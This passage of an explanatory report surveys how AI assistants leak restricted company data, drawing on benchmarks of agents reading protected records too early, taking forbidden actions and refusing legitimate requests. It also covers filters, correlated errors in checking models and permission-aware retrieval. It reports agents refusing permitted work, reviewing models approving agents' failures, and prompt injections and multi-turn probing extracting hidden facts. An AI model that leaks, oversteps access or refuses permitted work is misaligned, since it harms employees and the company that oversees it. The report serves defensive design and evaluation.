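Zhao and Lin built *DEPUTYBENCH*, the test set with the accounts-payable agent, to find out whether agents can tell authorized requests from unauthorized ones when the wording doesn't reveal which is which. Each of its 100 tasks comes in two versions, which differ in the fact that decides whether the request is authorized. The policies, the tools and almost all the records are the same in both versions, and in 98 of the tasks the text the agent receives at the start is also identical. In the payment task, the new recipient has passed verification in one version and failed it in the other. The agent has to look up the result to know whether the payment is authorized.

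To pass a task, an agent must complete the work in the authorized version and commit no violation in either version. An agent that always refuses or always complies therefore fails every task. Ordinary code scores each run from a log of what the agent read and did. In 42 of the tasks, the policy restricts what the agent may read, usually until the agent has confirmed some condition.

In November 2026 Zhao and Lin reported results for 11 model configurations, the best of which passed just under 60% of the tasks. The table shows four of them, with violations as a share of runs of the unauthorized version and refusals as a share of runs of the authorized one. In a read-only violation, the agent opens a record it should not have but does nothing further with it. A substantive violation is a forbidden action, such as making a payment, exporting a file or passing on what the agent has read.

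| Model | Tasks passed | Read-only violations | Substantive violations | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 59.8% | 5.7% | 2.0% | 31.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 59.3% | 34.3% | 0.0% | 7.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 27.3% | 34.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro (ByteDance) | 12.0% | 26.0% | 35.9% | 32.2% |

Astra and Neon pass almost the same share of tasks but fail in opposite ways. Astra usually reads the policy first, but often stops before reaching the deciding record and refuses work it should have done. Neon tends to fetch everything it might need at once, so it nearly always finds the deciding record. It never took a forbidden action, but it opened many protected records too early. On the 42 tasks that restrict reading, Neon passed 10.3% and Astra 72.2%. On the other 58, Neon passed 94.8% and Astra 50.9%.

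Of the 1,115 violations by all 11 configurations, 78.3% were premature reads, 12.4% were actions the agent took before it had enough evidence, and only 9.3% were wrong decisions by an agent that had already seen the deciding facts.

Norwell might not worry much about premature reads, since no person has received anything yet, and might count only substantive violations. Neon had none in 292 runs, but a model that leaked on 1% of such requests would have about a 5% chance of matching that result. A 1% leak rate would mean 2,500 leaks a year at Norwell.

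A second experiment helps explain why agents read too early. Zhao and Lin wrote 24 new tasks, 12 of which restrict reading, and fixed their content before running any model on them. Four models attempted each version three times. On the 12 tasks that restrict reading, success ranged from 30.6% for Doubao-Seed to 86.1% for Astra, and every violation was a premature read. Zhao and Lin then added a checklist of about sixty words to the request, which listed the policy and the conditions to confirm without indicating whether those conditions were met. Success rose to between 97.2% and 100%, and premature reads fell from 54 in 144 runs to 1. The models could evidently apply the rules, but without the checklist they often did not account for the possibility that a rule covered the reading itself.

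The checklist is less of a solution than these figures suggest. Someone at Norwell has to know which conditions govern each task and write them down, and once that is done, ordinary code can often enforce them. Zhao and Lin didn't test a general instruction to check authorization before reading, which wouldn't require a list of conditions for each task. After they corrected for multiple comparisons, only Doubao-Seed's improvement remained statistically significant. They treat an agent's judgement as one layer of defence and conclude that business systems must still enforce authorization themselves.

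These percentages don't predict how often an agent would break the rules at Norwell. Zhao and Lin chose the 100 tasks partly by how models performed on them, so the set is harder than ordinary work. They did not select the later tasks this way. On the 12 later tasks that restrict reading, Neon read too early in 36.1% of unauthorized runs, compared with 81.7% on the corresponding tasks in the main set. On the 12 that restrict only actions, all four models passed every time. An overall rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks, and Norwell would have to find out its own mix.

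Even a small share of hard cases can push leaks above a strict limit, though. Suppose 1% of Norwell's 250,000 at-risk questions are as hard as the *DEPUTYBENCH* tasks, and the assistant leaks on 2% of those and never on any other question. It would still leak 50 times a year, when the limit is one.

### Messages to other people

In the payment task, the agent has to work out whether the request itself is allowed. An assistant that writes messages for a user can also leak information that the user is allowed to see but the recipient is not. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, April 2026) tested nine models on 125 simulated cases of this kind. An employee asks an agent to write to a manager, a subordinate, a colleague or someone outside the company. The agent searches mail, chats and meeting notes, which normally contain four pieces of information that belong in the message and four that the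 recipient should not get. In a negotiation, for example, one of the sensitive pieces might be the price at which the company would walk away.

Every case is at risk by design, so the share of messages that disclose at least one sensitive piece is a leak rate on at-risk questions. It ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate partly because its messages contained only 53.1% of the information they needed, compared with 95.0% for Grok-3. OpenAI's GPT-5 included 93.0% of the needed information and leaked in 27.8% of cases. Across the models, more complete messages tended to leak more, but the correlation was moderate (about 0.4).

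GPT-5 leaked more often when the simulated user stressed that the task was important and asked it to be thorough. When the user also listed the sources to draw on, without first considering what was in them, the share of messages with a leak nearly doubled. An employee in a hurry might well do both without meaning to obtain or spread anything restricted.

Instructions to be careful helped only a little, and most of the leaks remained. A general instruction to withhold sensitive information cut GPT-5's leak rate from 27.8% to 21.3%, but it also cut the share of needed information in the messages from 93.0% to 81.0%. Fu and colleagues also tested asking the model to consider, for each item, whether it was appropriate for this sender to share it with this recipient. With that instruction, the leak rate was 22.1% and the messages included 84.9% of the needed information.

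These rates are approximate, because the model that judged whether each message disclosed an item agreed with human judges 83% to 91% of the time. A difference of a few points between two of the tested models therefore means little. Newer models have also since surpassed those tested.

### Whether better models will solve the problem

Leaks don't necessarily become rarer as models improve, which suggests that they aren't simply mistakes. Fu and colleagues found that the larger versions of GPT-4.1 wrote more complete messages than the smaller ones but also leaked more. The researchers suggest that small models often overlook a sensitive detail in a long transcript and therefore can't repeat it. Letting GPT-5 reason for longer reduced its leaks only slightly.

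*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, November 2026) provides better evidence on recent models. In each of its 100 tasks, an agent works a simulated day in an office job with colleagues played by other models. The tasks include 566 checks, each on one thing the agent must or must not do, and 36 of these checks concern keeping information confidential. Barres and colleagues tested 11 models, most of them at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 20 configurations.

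The three strongest agent configurations failed 31.4% of the checks on keeping confidences and 8.3% of all other checks. The three weakest failed 48.2% and 28.2%, respectively. The strongest configurations' failure rate was therefore about 70% lower than the weakest's on the other checks, but only about 35% lower on keeping confidences.

Barres and colleagues also compared their results with an index of general capability that combines scores from many benchmarks. Across 15 models, the pass rate on the other checks had a correlation of 0.87 with the index, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For keeping confidences, the correlation was only 0.30, which could be due to chance with so few models. A buyer therefore can't assume that a generally more capable model is also better at keeping confidences.

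This result is less certain than it may seem from the gap between 0.87 and 0.30. It rests on 36 checks in 27 tasks, and human reviewers agreed with the grading model less often on these checks than on the rest. Barres and colleagues had also kept only tasks that at least one of four models failed. When they excluded those four models and the newer versions of two of them, the gap narrowed and was no longer statistically significant.

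At higher reasoning effort, agents had 30% fewer failures on checks that required an action, but only 10% fewer on checks that forbade one.

The most common failure on checks of discretion and fairness was a refusal that revealed the secret. Such refusals made up 20% of these failures overall and 29% among the three strongest configurations. Norwell's assistant failed in the same way when its refusal named the Aldous Valve acquisition file. An evaluation that only counts refusals would score such an answer as a success.

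People find it hard to be discreet too. Professionals who took the agent's place, some of them with an AI assistant, did about as well on these checks as the average agent. They would probably do better in their own jobs, because here they had to learn about an unfamiliar company while the clock ran eight times faster than real time. Even so, it isn't realistic to compare agents with a perfectly discreet employee.

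### Instructions, a second model or fine-tuning

A company that wants a model to apply access rules can put the rules in the model's instructions, have a second model check its work, or fine-tune it on examples. Klisura and colleagues compared these three methods in 2025. The models they tested were small or cheap even then and are now far behind current ones, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the reasons for the differences between the methods still apply.

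The models had to turn questions into database queries, or refuse if the user's role did not allow access to the necessary tables and columns. Klisura and colleagues used two collections of databases, Spider and BIRD. BIRD has more complicated databases and longer permission lists. The table shows results for one model, Mistral-7B. Each score runs from 0 to 1 and combines two kinds of error, permitting what the rules forbid and refusing what they allow.

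| Method | Spider | BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the instructions | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Second model checks each query | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Fine-tuning on examples from Spider | 0.93 | 0.66 |

The second model had an easier task than the first because it received a finished query, which names every table and column it will use, rather than a question in ordinary words. In one of the paper's examples, a user without access to salaries asks for the average salary in each department. A single model wrote the query anyway, whereas the checking model rejected it because it used the salary column. Ordinary code can also check a query's tables and columns against the user's permissions.

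Fine-tuning worked best on Spider, but the improvement only partly carried over to BIRD, which the model had not been trained on. A company whose databases change would have to keep retraining the model. Smaller models sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then produced the forbidden query anyway. In this experiment the restricted data stayed in the databases; a model that has learned restricted data is harder to control.

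All three methods did worse with longer permission lists. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, with a second copy of itself as a checker, scored 0.90 when the list was about 2,700 characters long and 0.69 when it was about 22,700. The fine-tuned Mistral fell from 0.77 to 0.55.

The paper does not make entirely clear how many of the additional errors were leaks. It reports that the pair of GPT models permitted 5.5% of forbidden requests with short lists and 33.0% with long ones. But the same table reports that the pair caught 97.4% of forbidden requests with long lists, which would mean it permitted only 2.6%. At least one of these figures must be wrong or mislabelled. For the fine-tuned model, both measures show a steep rise in leaks.

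Listing the permissions of 20,000 employees would take far more than 22,700 characters. Norwell could give the model only the rules for the person asking, but software that can select those rules can usually apply them too.

Klisura and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini on OrgAccess, a set of workplace requests that a model must grant in full, grant in part or reject. Adding a checking step raised the model's average score from 0.29 to 0.38 on the easiest requests and from 0.20 to 0.25 on the hardest. The model did worst on requests it should grant in part. Such requests are common in practice. For example, a manager may be allowed to see one team's salaries but not the whole department's, and a useful assistant should answer the permitted part of the question.

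### Output filters

An output filter examines an answer or message before anyone receives it. Data loss prevention tools work best on text in a fixed format. Payment card numbers, for instance, have standard lengths and a last digit that depends on the others, so ordinary code can detect these numbers with few errors.

Most restricted information has no such form. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a filter that a payments company applies to text before sending it to outside AI suppliers. The filter combines fixed patterns with a specially trained model that takes the surrounding words into account, since a date that is harmless in one message may be confidential in another. Its accuracy varies with the type of data, so the company uses it to reduce exposure and does not rely on it to stop every sensitive value.

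Fixed patterns also miss paraphrases, because nobody can list every wording in advance. A model that compares meanings does better. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) used one to find disclosures where fixed patterns were inconclusive. The model was accurate enough to be useful, but in a sample labelled by people it missed 2 of 32 disclosures and wrongly flagged 3 of 267 harmless passages.

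Even a filter that recognized every salary would need to check whether the recipient is allowed to see it. Without that check, it would have to either block salaries sent to both the payroll office and the purchasing clerk or allow both.

Ogundoyin and Ikram tested filters in simulated groups of AI agents that pass information to one another as they work. Without a filter, 96.7% of the unauthorized disclosures went through. Presidio, an open-source tool for finding personal data, reduced this to 35.5%. A filter that removed every sensitive value it found reduced it to 28.3%, but left only 20.5% of the authorized disclosures intact. Ogundoyin and Ikram's own filter, which checks whether the recipient may have a value before removing it, let through 29.25% of the unauthorized disclosures and preserved 94.1% of the authorized ones.

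Taking the recipient into account therefore prevented most false denials but did not reduce leaks further. A filter has to find a restricted value before it can look up who may see it, and 95.5% of the remaining leaks occurred because the filter missed the value.

Filters also have to catch disclosures in what a model writes about its own editing. A user might tell an assistant to remove an acquisition from a supplier report, and the assistant might add a note that it has removed all mention of the acquisition. *Nothing to See Here* (2026) tested a filter that deletes such sentences when a scanner recognizes them. The filter made disclosure much rarer but did not eliminate it.

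Output filters work best on a short list of exact secrets, such as passwords. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a filter that searched answers for known secret values let none through in 15,000 attacks. Norwell could protect its passwords this way, but the filter would miss an approximate salary, which is just as sensitive as the exact figure.

### The arithmetic of combined checks

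Since no single check is good enough, Norwell might put two in a row: a filter that examines every answer, and a reviewing model that examines whatever the filter passes. Suppose each misses 1% of leaks when tested alone. If their misses are independent, the pair misses 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 leak in 10,000. But if the reviewing model misses 30% of the leaks that got past the filter, the pair misses 0.01 × 0.30, or 3 in 1,000, which is 30 times as many. The general formula is:

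combined miss rate = filter's miss rate × share of the filter's misses that the reviewing model also misses

The table shows the result for Norwell in the worst case, in which the assistant would leak on all 250,000 at-risk questions a year if nothing stopped it.

| Share of the filter's misses that the reviewing model also misses | Combined miss rate | Leaks a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 4 in a million | 1 |
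| 1% (independent) | 100 in a million | 25 |
| 10% | 1,000 in a million | 250 |
| 30% | 3,000 in a million | 750 |
| 70% | 7,000 in a million | 1,750 |

The 30% is only an example, but there is good reason to expect considerable overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. This agreement was higher among more accurate models, even those from different companies.

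That study measured how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong. Combined checks depend more on how often the models are wrong on the same cases. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives some indication of this, as all 15 models were wrong together on 1.6% of its questions. Even if each model had been wrong on half the questions, independent errors would have made all 15 fail together on only about 3 questions in 100,000. The best model was wrong on 9.5% of the questions, so always picking a model that was right, where there was one, would have reduced errors only to about a sixth of that model's. A simple majority vote did worse than the best model alone.

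Using a different kind of checker as a backup may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of automated judge and found that they tended to make mistakes on the same cases, so backing up one with the other brought only small gains.

The highest estimate of the overlap comes from Barres and colleagues. They gave five models the records of 446 working days and asked whether the agent had handled each day well, without showing them the list of checks. Four of the five raised no objection to 62% to 78% of the days on which the agent had failed. In many cases the reviewing model described exactly what the agent had done wrong and approved of it. A reviewing model therefore adds little protection if it has to judge without the rules. One that is given the rules should do considerably better, as the checking model did in Klisura and colleagues'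 study.

Norwell can measure the overlap itself by collecting leaks that got past the filter and testing the reviewing model on them. Testing it on a general sample of leaks would produce the reassuring 1%, which doesn't measure how well the model catches leaks the filter missed.

Making up for the overlap with more checks is expensive. If every further check misses 30% of the leaks that reach it, Norwell needs seven of them behind the filter to get below 4 in a million. It would probably need more, because the leaks that get past several checks are the hardest to recognize. If the filter and the seven checks each wrongly refuse a different 0.1% of the 24.75 million questions that are not at risk, employees also face 198,000 false denials a year, at a cost of nearly $1 million.

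Even Norwell's looser limit for ordinary project files, 250 in a million, is hard to meet this way. If the assistant leaks on 2% of at-risk questions and a filter independently misses 1% of those leaks, the final leak rate is 200 in a million, just within the limit. If the filter misses 30% of the leaks because it and the assistant fail in the same cases, the rate is 6,000 in a million.

### What these checks are still good for

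Models and filters are most valuable behind a deterministic permission check, because they fail for different reasons than the check does. If a folder of salary letters is open to all staff by mistake, the permission check will give the purchasing clerk access, but a filter that looks for salaries in answers to people outside personnel may still stop the answer. Over-broad permissions could cause up to 250 leaks a year at Norwell, and a filter that caught nine out of ten would reduce that to 25. Each caught leak would also help staff find a permission to correct.

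Models and filters can also help protect information that has no permission record of its own. File checks could not stop the assistant from working out the departed engineer's salary, but a model that reads the finished answer can detect that it contains an individual's pay. The model will miss some of these answers, but in this case it isn't replacing a more reliable check.

A model that considers permissions can save time even when it does not enforce them. Klisura and colleagues simulated 2,000 database requests in which an agent could retry up to three times. An agent that ignored permissions kept rewriting queries for requests that could never succeed. One that considered permissions first needed 2,734 model calls instead of 5,168, and its average response time was 0.5 seconds instead of 4.4. If the database enforces permissions itself, the agent's mistakes may waste a query or turn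 away someone entitled to an answer, but they do not give anyone access to a restricted table.

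## Checking permissions when documents are retrieved

A model can't disclose a salary that never enters its input, so *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) recommends checking permissions before retrieval, outside the model. To follow this advice, Norwell has to correct its recorded permissions, copy them accurately into the search index, and decide when in the search to apply them.

*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that restricted facts can leak once a model has read them, even if software removes copied wording from its answers. The researchers gave models documents that a policy barred them from quoting, and the software eliminated copied runs of 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). But a simulated attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous answer, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one of the models.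 After one question the share was only 3.3%, so a test with one question per secret would have made the system look safe.

### Correcting the recorded permissions

According to John, over-broad permissions come from public links, sites shared with the whole company, and group access that nobody has reviewed in years. Microsoft says Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to view, so even when it works as designed, it can show them documents they should not have access to.

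Before AI assistants, such mistakes often did little harm because finding the exposed files took effort. Suppose the purchasing clerk can open 400,000 of Norwell's files, 200 of them by mistake. Someone opening files at random would need to open about 2,000 to find one of the 200, which would take five and a half hours at ten seconds a file. The assistant searches all 400,000 in about a second, and it may bring up a salary letter when the clerk has asked about something else. John describes a comic sketch in which an employee asks Copilot for help with her quarterly goals and learns from a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" that her job ends in February. Bargury, whose company sells monitoring for agents, reports many real cases of agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had it.

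Even a perfect check at retrieval will enforce permissions that are wrong, so Norwell has to find and correct them. To stay within its limit of one pay leak a year, it can allow no more than 25 in a million at-risk pay questions to reach a file that is open by mistake.

The usual remedy is an access review, in which a folder's owner confirms or removes each person who can open it. An owner with 3,000 names to check is likely to approve them all. Norwell would do better to start with the files most likely to cause a leak. Ordinary code can list the files that contain salary figures or sit in folders named for appraisals, and count how many people outside personnel can open each. Norwell can then review a salary file open to all 20,000 employees before one open to a single extra colleague.

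Company-wide links need a separate search, since anyone can create one for a single file in an otherwise closed folder. Norwell can list these links, cancel those that nobody has used for months, and change the default so that new links work only for named people.

A sensitivity label marks a document as confidential, for example, and other software then applies rules to every document with that label, such as keeping it out of the assistant's answers. Labels help when a permission is wrong, but only if somebody has labelled the document, and the software that applies the rules can fail. John reports that the February 2026 fault in Copilot affected emails labelled confidential in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders. The users could already read these emails, so few of the summaries are likely to have been leaks. If the same fault had affected shared folders, there would probably have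 been more leaks at a company that relied on labels to make up for wrong permissions.

Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks in a Copilot deployment and publishes a step-by-step plan for fixing it. A language model can also help. *Authorization Before Retrieval* accepts using AI to write and review access policies, as long as people remain responsible for what the policies are meant to achieve. For example, a model could flag a folder of offer letters that the whole company can open, and the personnel department would decide whether to restrict access.

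Norwell can launch its assistant before the clean-up is finished if it leaves each folder out of the search index until the owner has reviewed it, and accepts some false denials in the meantime. An administrator can sign in with a test account that has only the access every employee gets, and ask the assistant about salaries, redundancies and illnesses. Any restricted material the assistant returns is open to the entire company.

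### Copying permissions into the search index

A search index holds a copy of the company's documents, cut into passages. The access control list stays with the original unless the indexing software copies it too. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) attach ownership information to each document as it enters the index, and every passage cut from the document inherits it. They work at the software company Red Hat and tested the design in OGX, an open-source system for running AI agents.

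The label on a passage can name people or groups. Suppose 300 people belong to the group "payroll" and 50,000 passages are open to it. If each label lists all 300 names, removing one person means changing 50,000 labels. If each label names only the group, removing that person takes one change to the group's membership, because the system looks up the user's groups when a question arrives. Groups often contain other groups, so the lookup has to follow the whole chain. For example, a member of "payroll Leeds" may have access to a passage only because that group belongs to "payroll", which belongs to "personnel".

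Inheritance causes a similar problem. In most file systems, a document takes its permissions from its folder unless someone has set different ones. When Norwell restricts access to a folder of 3,000 files, the file system records one change, but if each file has 20 passages, the index has to update 60,000 labels. Indexing software that looks only for edited files will miss the change.

A passage drawn from several documents, such as an automatic summary of two reports, should be open only to people who may read all of them. Some passages, such as the pay table in a departmental plan, are more restricted than the rest of their document. An index that records permissions by document can't protect these passages separately, but Norwell can move the table into its own file.

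The system also needs a rule for passages without a label. Liu and colleagues removed 12.5% of the labels in their test and let the search treat unlabelled text as open. The filter had kept restricted documents out when the labels were complete, but with the gaps, the models copied restricted text word for word in 9.4% to 12.5% of cases, roughly the same share as the missing labels. If leaks at Norwell were also proportional to missing labels, losing the label on only one restricted passage in a thousand could cause 250 leaks a year. Treating unlabelled text as closed turns these leaks into false denials, which employees will report.

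### The delay before a withdrawn permission takes effect

When someone loses access to a document, the change has to travel from the file store or staff directory to the index. Until it arrives, the assistant goes on answering from the old permissions. Suppose this takes an hour at Norwell, and that Norwell withdraws somebody's access to something 50,000 times a year, as people change teams and projects end. Most of these people never ask about the material again. If each asks a question that draws on it once in 1,000 working hours, on average, the expected number of leaks is:

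leaks per year = withdrawals per year × relevant questions per hour × delay in hours = 50,000 × 0.001 × 1 = 50

Norwell's limits for all classes of data add up to about 51 leaks a year, and the delay alone would cause nearly that many. Many of these leaks would only show a person what they could read the day before, so they would do less harm than others. The delay would have to be no more than 72 seconds to reduce these leaks to one a year.

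Delay does the most damage when access is withdrawn to correct a mistake. For example, the personnel department might find a folder of salary letters open to everyone and close it at ten in the morning. Everyone involved would then believe the problem was fixed. But Norwell's at-risk pay questions come to about 160 a day, or 20 an hour over an eight-hour day. If the folder can answer a quarter of them, the assistant could leak pay five times by eleven o'clock, which is five years' allowance.

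Much of the delay depends on how often the index checks for changes. If it checks every hour, a change waits half an hour on average. *Quantifying the Intrusiveness of Retrofitting Retrieval-Augmented Generation onto Legacy Software Systems* (2026) describes an index that checked every two seconds. New records took 0.9 seconds on average to enter the index, and 2.0 seconds at most. The test used new records, but a permission change would wait in the same way. With an average delay of one second, Norwell could expect about one such leak in 70 years.

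A queue can also delay changes. In *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem: how to hide new, possibly malicious documents that nobody has vetted by a deadline. When the command to hide a document waited behind a long backlog of vetting work, documents stayed visible for about 50 times the intended period. With a separate scheduler for these commands, documents disappeared roughly on time. Norwell should likewise process withdrawals separately from the indexing of new files, which may back up for hours after someone uploads a large archive.

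Xu and colleagues also point out that a change in a database field has no effect until the search applies it. For instance, the sign-in token that lists a user's groups may remain valid for an hour even if the index is up to date. The delay can be measured reliably only across the whole path, by withdrawing a test account's access to a file, asking about the file every few seconds, and noting when the answers stop. A buyer can ask a vendor to do this in a demonstration.

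When someone deletes a document, many vector databases mark its entry as deleted but remove it only later. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) found that someone who can read the index files directly may be able to reconstruct text from these leftover vectors. The assistant's ordinary users can't do this, but an administrator or a thief with a backup might. Backups also preserve old permissions, so after restoring one, Norwell has to reapply every withdrawal of access made since the backup date before it lets anyone search.

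### Filtering after the search or during it

Comparing a question with every passage in a large index would be slow, so most vector databases search approximately. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) describes a common method called HNSW, which links each vector to some of its neighbours in a graph with several layers. The search starts in the sparse top layer and repeatedly moves to the linked vector closest to the question, going down through the layers to the dense bottom one. There it keeps a list of the best candidates so far, typically five to ten times as many as the results it needs, and returns the closest few.

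Arceo and Narsing measured how often such a search returns one tenant's data to another when it has no permission filter. Tenants are departments or customers that share a system but aren't allowed to see each other's data. In a test with synthetic vectors that made different tenants' documents look very similar, 52% of queries returned another tenant's passages. In a separate test, users deliberately asked for another department's documents, such as engineering files requested by someone in finance, and 98% to 100% of these attempts succeeded. Both figures measure what the search returned, and a model wouldn't necessarily have repeated all of it.

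With a filter, none of the probes returned forbidden passages. Neither did any of 90 prompt injections, 62% to 80% of which had succeeded without the filter. In the synthetic test, filtering also raised the share of relevant passages among the top five results from 20% to 43%, because other tenants' documents no longer took up places there.

The simplest approach is to filter documents after the search. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, part of the documentation for a permission-checking system, describes two ways to do this. The software can check whether the user may view each document the search found, or it can fetch a list of everything the user may read and keep only the search results on that list. Either way, only the permitted documents go to the model.

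Removing forbidden passages after the search is safe but can leave the model with almost nothing to answer from. Arceo and Narsing tested a search that fetched five times as many candidates as it needed and then removed the forbidden ones. They measured recall at 5, the share of the five best permitted passages that the search returned.

| Passages in the index | Recall at 5 with filtering after the search |
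|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 |

Leaks stayed at zero throughout, but at 50,000 passages the search found only one of the passages it should have found in every 100 questions, because other tenants' passages had filled the list of candidates. People would not use an assistant that missed this much, even if it never leaked anything.

According to Xu and colleagues, a search that fetches α times as many candidates as it needs returns too few results exactly when the forbidden share of those candidates exceeds 1 − 1/α. If it fetches five times as many, the threshold is 80%. The average forbidden share across all questions matters little, because forbidden passages cluster around certain subjects. The clerk may be allowed to read nearly every passage close to a question about pump seals, but almost none close to a question about pay.

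Suppose the clerk asks how Norwell sets the pay of its design engineers, which the staff handbook explains. The assistant needs five passages, and the search fetches the 25 nearest to the question. One comes from the handbook, and the other 24 come from offer letters and appraisals that the clerk may not read. A filter after the search removes those 24, leaving only the handbook passage. Four other useful passages that the clerk is allowed to read rank 31st, 58th, 90th and 140th, so the search does not fetch them. Recall is 1 in 5, and the clerk gets an incomplete answer with no sign that anything is missing.

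A filter inside the search checks each passage as the search reaches it and leaves out forbidden ones. The search continues until it has five passages that the clerk may read. It finds all five handbook passages, and the model never receives an offer letter. Arceo and Narsing report that databases with this feature keep recall at 1.000 regardless of index size, and recommend them for real deployments.

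That figure may be too optimistic for approximate indexes. The search follows links between vectors, and if it isn't allowed to pass through forbidden ones, it can fail to reach permitted ones. If it is allowed to, it spends time on passages it can't return. Han and colleagues describe two earlier methods for reducing the problem. One adds links between vectors with the same label, and the other gives every vector more neighbours. Norwell should measure recall separately for employees with little access, because an average over all employees would hide their poor results.

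There is also a security objection to filtering after the search. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) summarizes Namboothiri's argument that authorization must come before any learned component, because the structure of a system that fetches first and filters later exposes forbidden content. Liu and colleagues report that this happened on 86.1% of queries in Namboothiri's test. The result probably differs from Arceo and Narsing's zero because the two figures measure different things. If the search fetches a forbidden passage and the filter then removes it, the passage has reached the software but no person, so it is not a leak under this report's definition. It becomes a leak if something between the search and the filter stores or reuses the text, such as a log that support staff can read, or a second model that reorders the candidates and writes a note about them. If Norwell filters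 after the search, it should do so before anything else stores or uses the results.

Filtering after the search has the advantage that it can check the current permissions in the file store, while a filter inside the search uses the copies in the index, which may be out of date. Norwell can use both. The index labels keep forbidden passages from crowding out permitted ones, and a live check on the few passages that remain catches recent withdrawals of access. Out-of-date labels then mainly affect people who have just gained access, who may have to wait until the index is updated. OGX runs a second filter after the search for every database, including those that filter during it. But Arceo and Narsing assume that a document's ownership never changes once it is in the index, so their tests don't show how well the combination handles withdrawn access.

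The checks take little time. In Arceo and Narsing's tests, identifying the user, evaluating the policy and finding the right store added about 19 milliseconds to answers that took several seconds. The load they put on the systems that hold the original documents may matter more. *Quantifying the Intrusiveness of Retrofitting Retrieval-Augmented Generation onto Legacy Software Systems* found that a busy retrieval service made an older application on the same machine take about 50% longer to respond, though the increase was only 2 to 4 milliseconds. Norwell's personnel database would have to handle permission checks from 100,000 questions a day, so the checks may need a separate server.

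### Separate indexes and database rules

Norwell could instead build a separate index for each group, containing only what that group may read. Searches are fast, recall is high, and there is no filter that could have a bug. But separate indexes take more storage. Suppose the index has 10 million passages, of which 400,000 are open to everybody and the rest belong to 40 departments with 240,000 each. Forty separate indexes, each with its own copy of the common passages, would hold 25.6 million passages, 2.56 times as many as a single index.

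Han and colleagues estimate the extra work of searching a single shared index by dividing the number of passages in the index by the number the user may read and rounding up. They call the result the inflation factor. The clerk may read 640,000 of the 10 million passages, so the factor is 16. A search that would keep 50 candidates in an index of only the clerk's permitted passages has to keep about 800 in the shared one to find the permitted results reliably. The main part of the search therefore takes about 16 times as much work. In the pay example, 800 candidates would have been enough to reach the handbook passage in 140th place.

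As a middle course, Norwell could put the common passages in one index and each department's passages in another. Everything would be stored once, and each search would cover two indexes. Han and colleagues' method, VEDA, generalizes this idea. It divides the data into blocks so that everything in a block is readable by exactly the same roles, then copies or merges blocks to minimize the work each search takes within a storage limit that the company sets. It searches the indexes in which the user may read everything before any mixed ones, and does extra work on a mixed index only if that could improve the results.

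With equal numbers of queries from each role, VEDA was 2.2 to 5.6 times as fast as SIEVE and 8.7 to 42.6 times as fast as HoneyBee, two earlier systems for building several indexes. The method suits companies that grant access through a fairly small number of stable roles. Many of Norwell's files are open to three or four people whom the owner chose individually, and a block for each such group would be tiny. For small blocks, Han and colleagues skip the index and compare the question with every passage, which is faster at that size. They also find that one shared index with a filter is more efficient for users who are allowed to read most of the data.

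Row-level security moves the check into the database that stores the passages. An administrator attaches a rule to a table, such as "return a row only if the user belongs to a group on the row's access list", and the database applies the rule to every query, whichever program sent it. This comes close to meeting Anderson's requirement that a check run on every access, because programmers don't have to remember to add the check to each query.

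In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) compared two designs on 50,000 documents belonging to 20 tenants. In the first, a program searched for vectors, looked up permissions in a separate table and combined the results. In the second, a single PostgreSQL query did all of this. Leakage was 0.2% with the first design and zero with the second over 1,000 queries, a sample too small to establish a rate as low as Norwell needs. The 0.2% is also weak evidence about real systems, because it comes from simulated filter bugs.

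The paper attributes the improvement to enforcement by the database engine, but the query it prints filters by tenant and permitted user in its own conditions. If a programmer left those conditions out, the query would return everyone's documents. Norwell would have to set up a row-level rule in the database itself to get the protection the paper describes.

The single query was also faster, cutting the typical time with a tenant and category filter from 1.77 to 0.46 milliseconds. Budigi and Sirigiri do not report recall, so it is unclear whether the search still found the best permitted passages. The text and its vector change in the same transaction, so neither is ever newer than the other. But this doesn't remove Norwell's delay, because its permissions come from the file store, the mail system and the staff directory, and still have to reach PostgreSQL.

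For very large companies, Budigi and Sirigiri suggest keeping recent documents in PostgreSQL and moving older ones to a specialized vector database with minimal filtering. That would be a mistake for personnel records, which stay sensitive for decades.

| Design | Recall | Speed | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter after the search | Poor when most nearby passages are forbidden | Fast, unless the search fetches many extra candidates | One copy |
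| Filter during the search | High if the index handles filters well | Slower for users with little access | One copy, with permission labels |
| Separate index per group | High | Fastest | Shared passages stored once per group |
| Row-level security | Varies with how the database searches | Fast in a test with 50,000 documents | One copy, with permission labels |

For most of Norwell's data, filtering by permission during the search and checking live permissions afterwards looks like the best choice. Pay, health and deal data could go in separate indexes that only a few people can search. There is little of this data, so the extra indexes would cost little, and a mistake in the main filter would not expose it.

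### Filters that infer permissions

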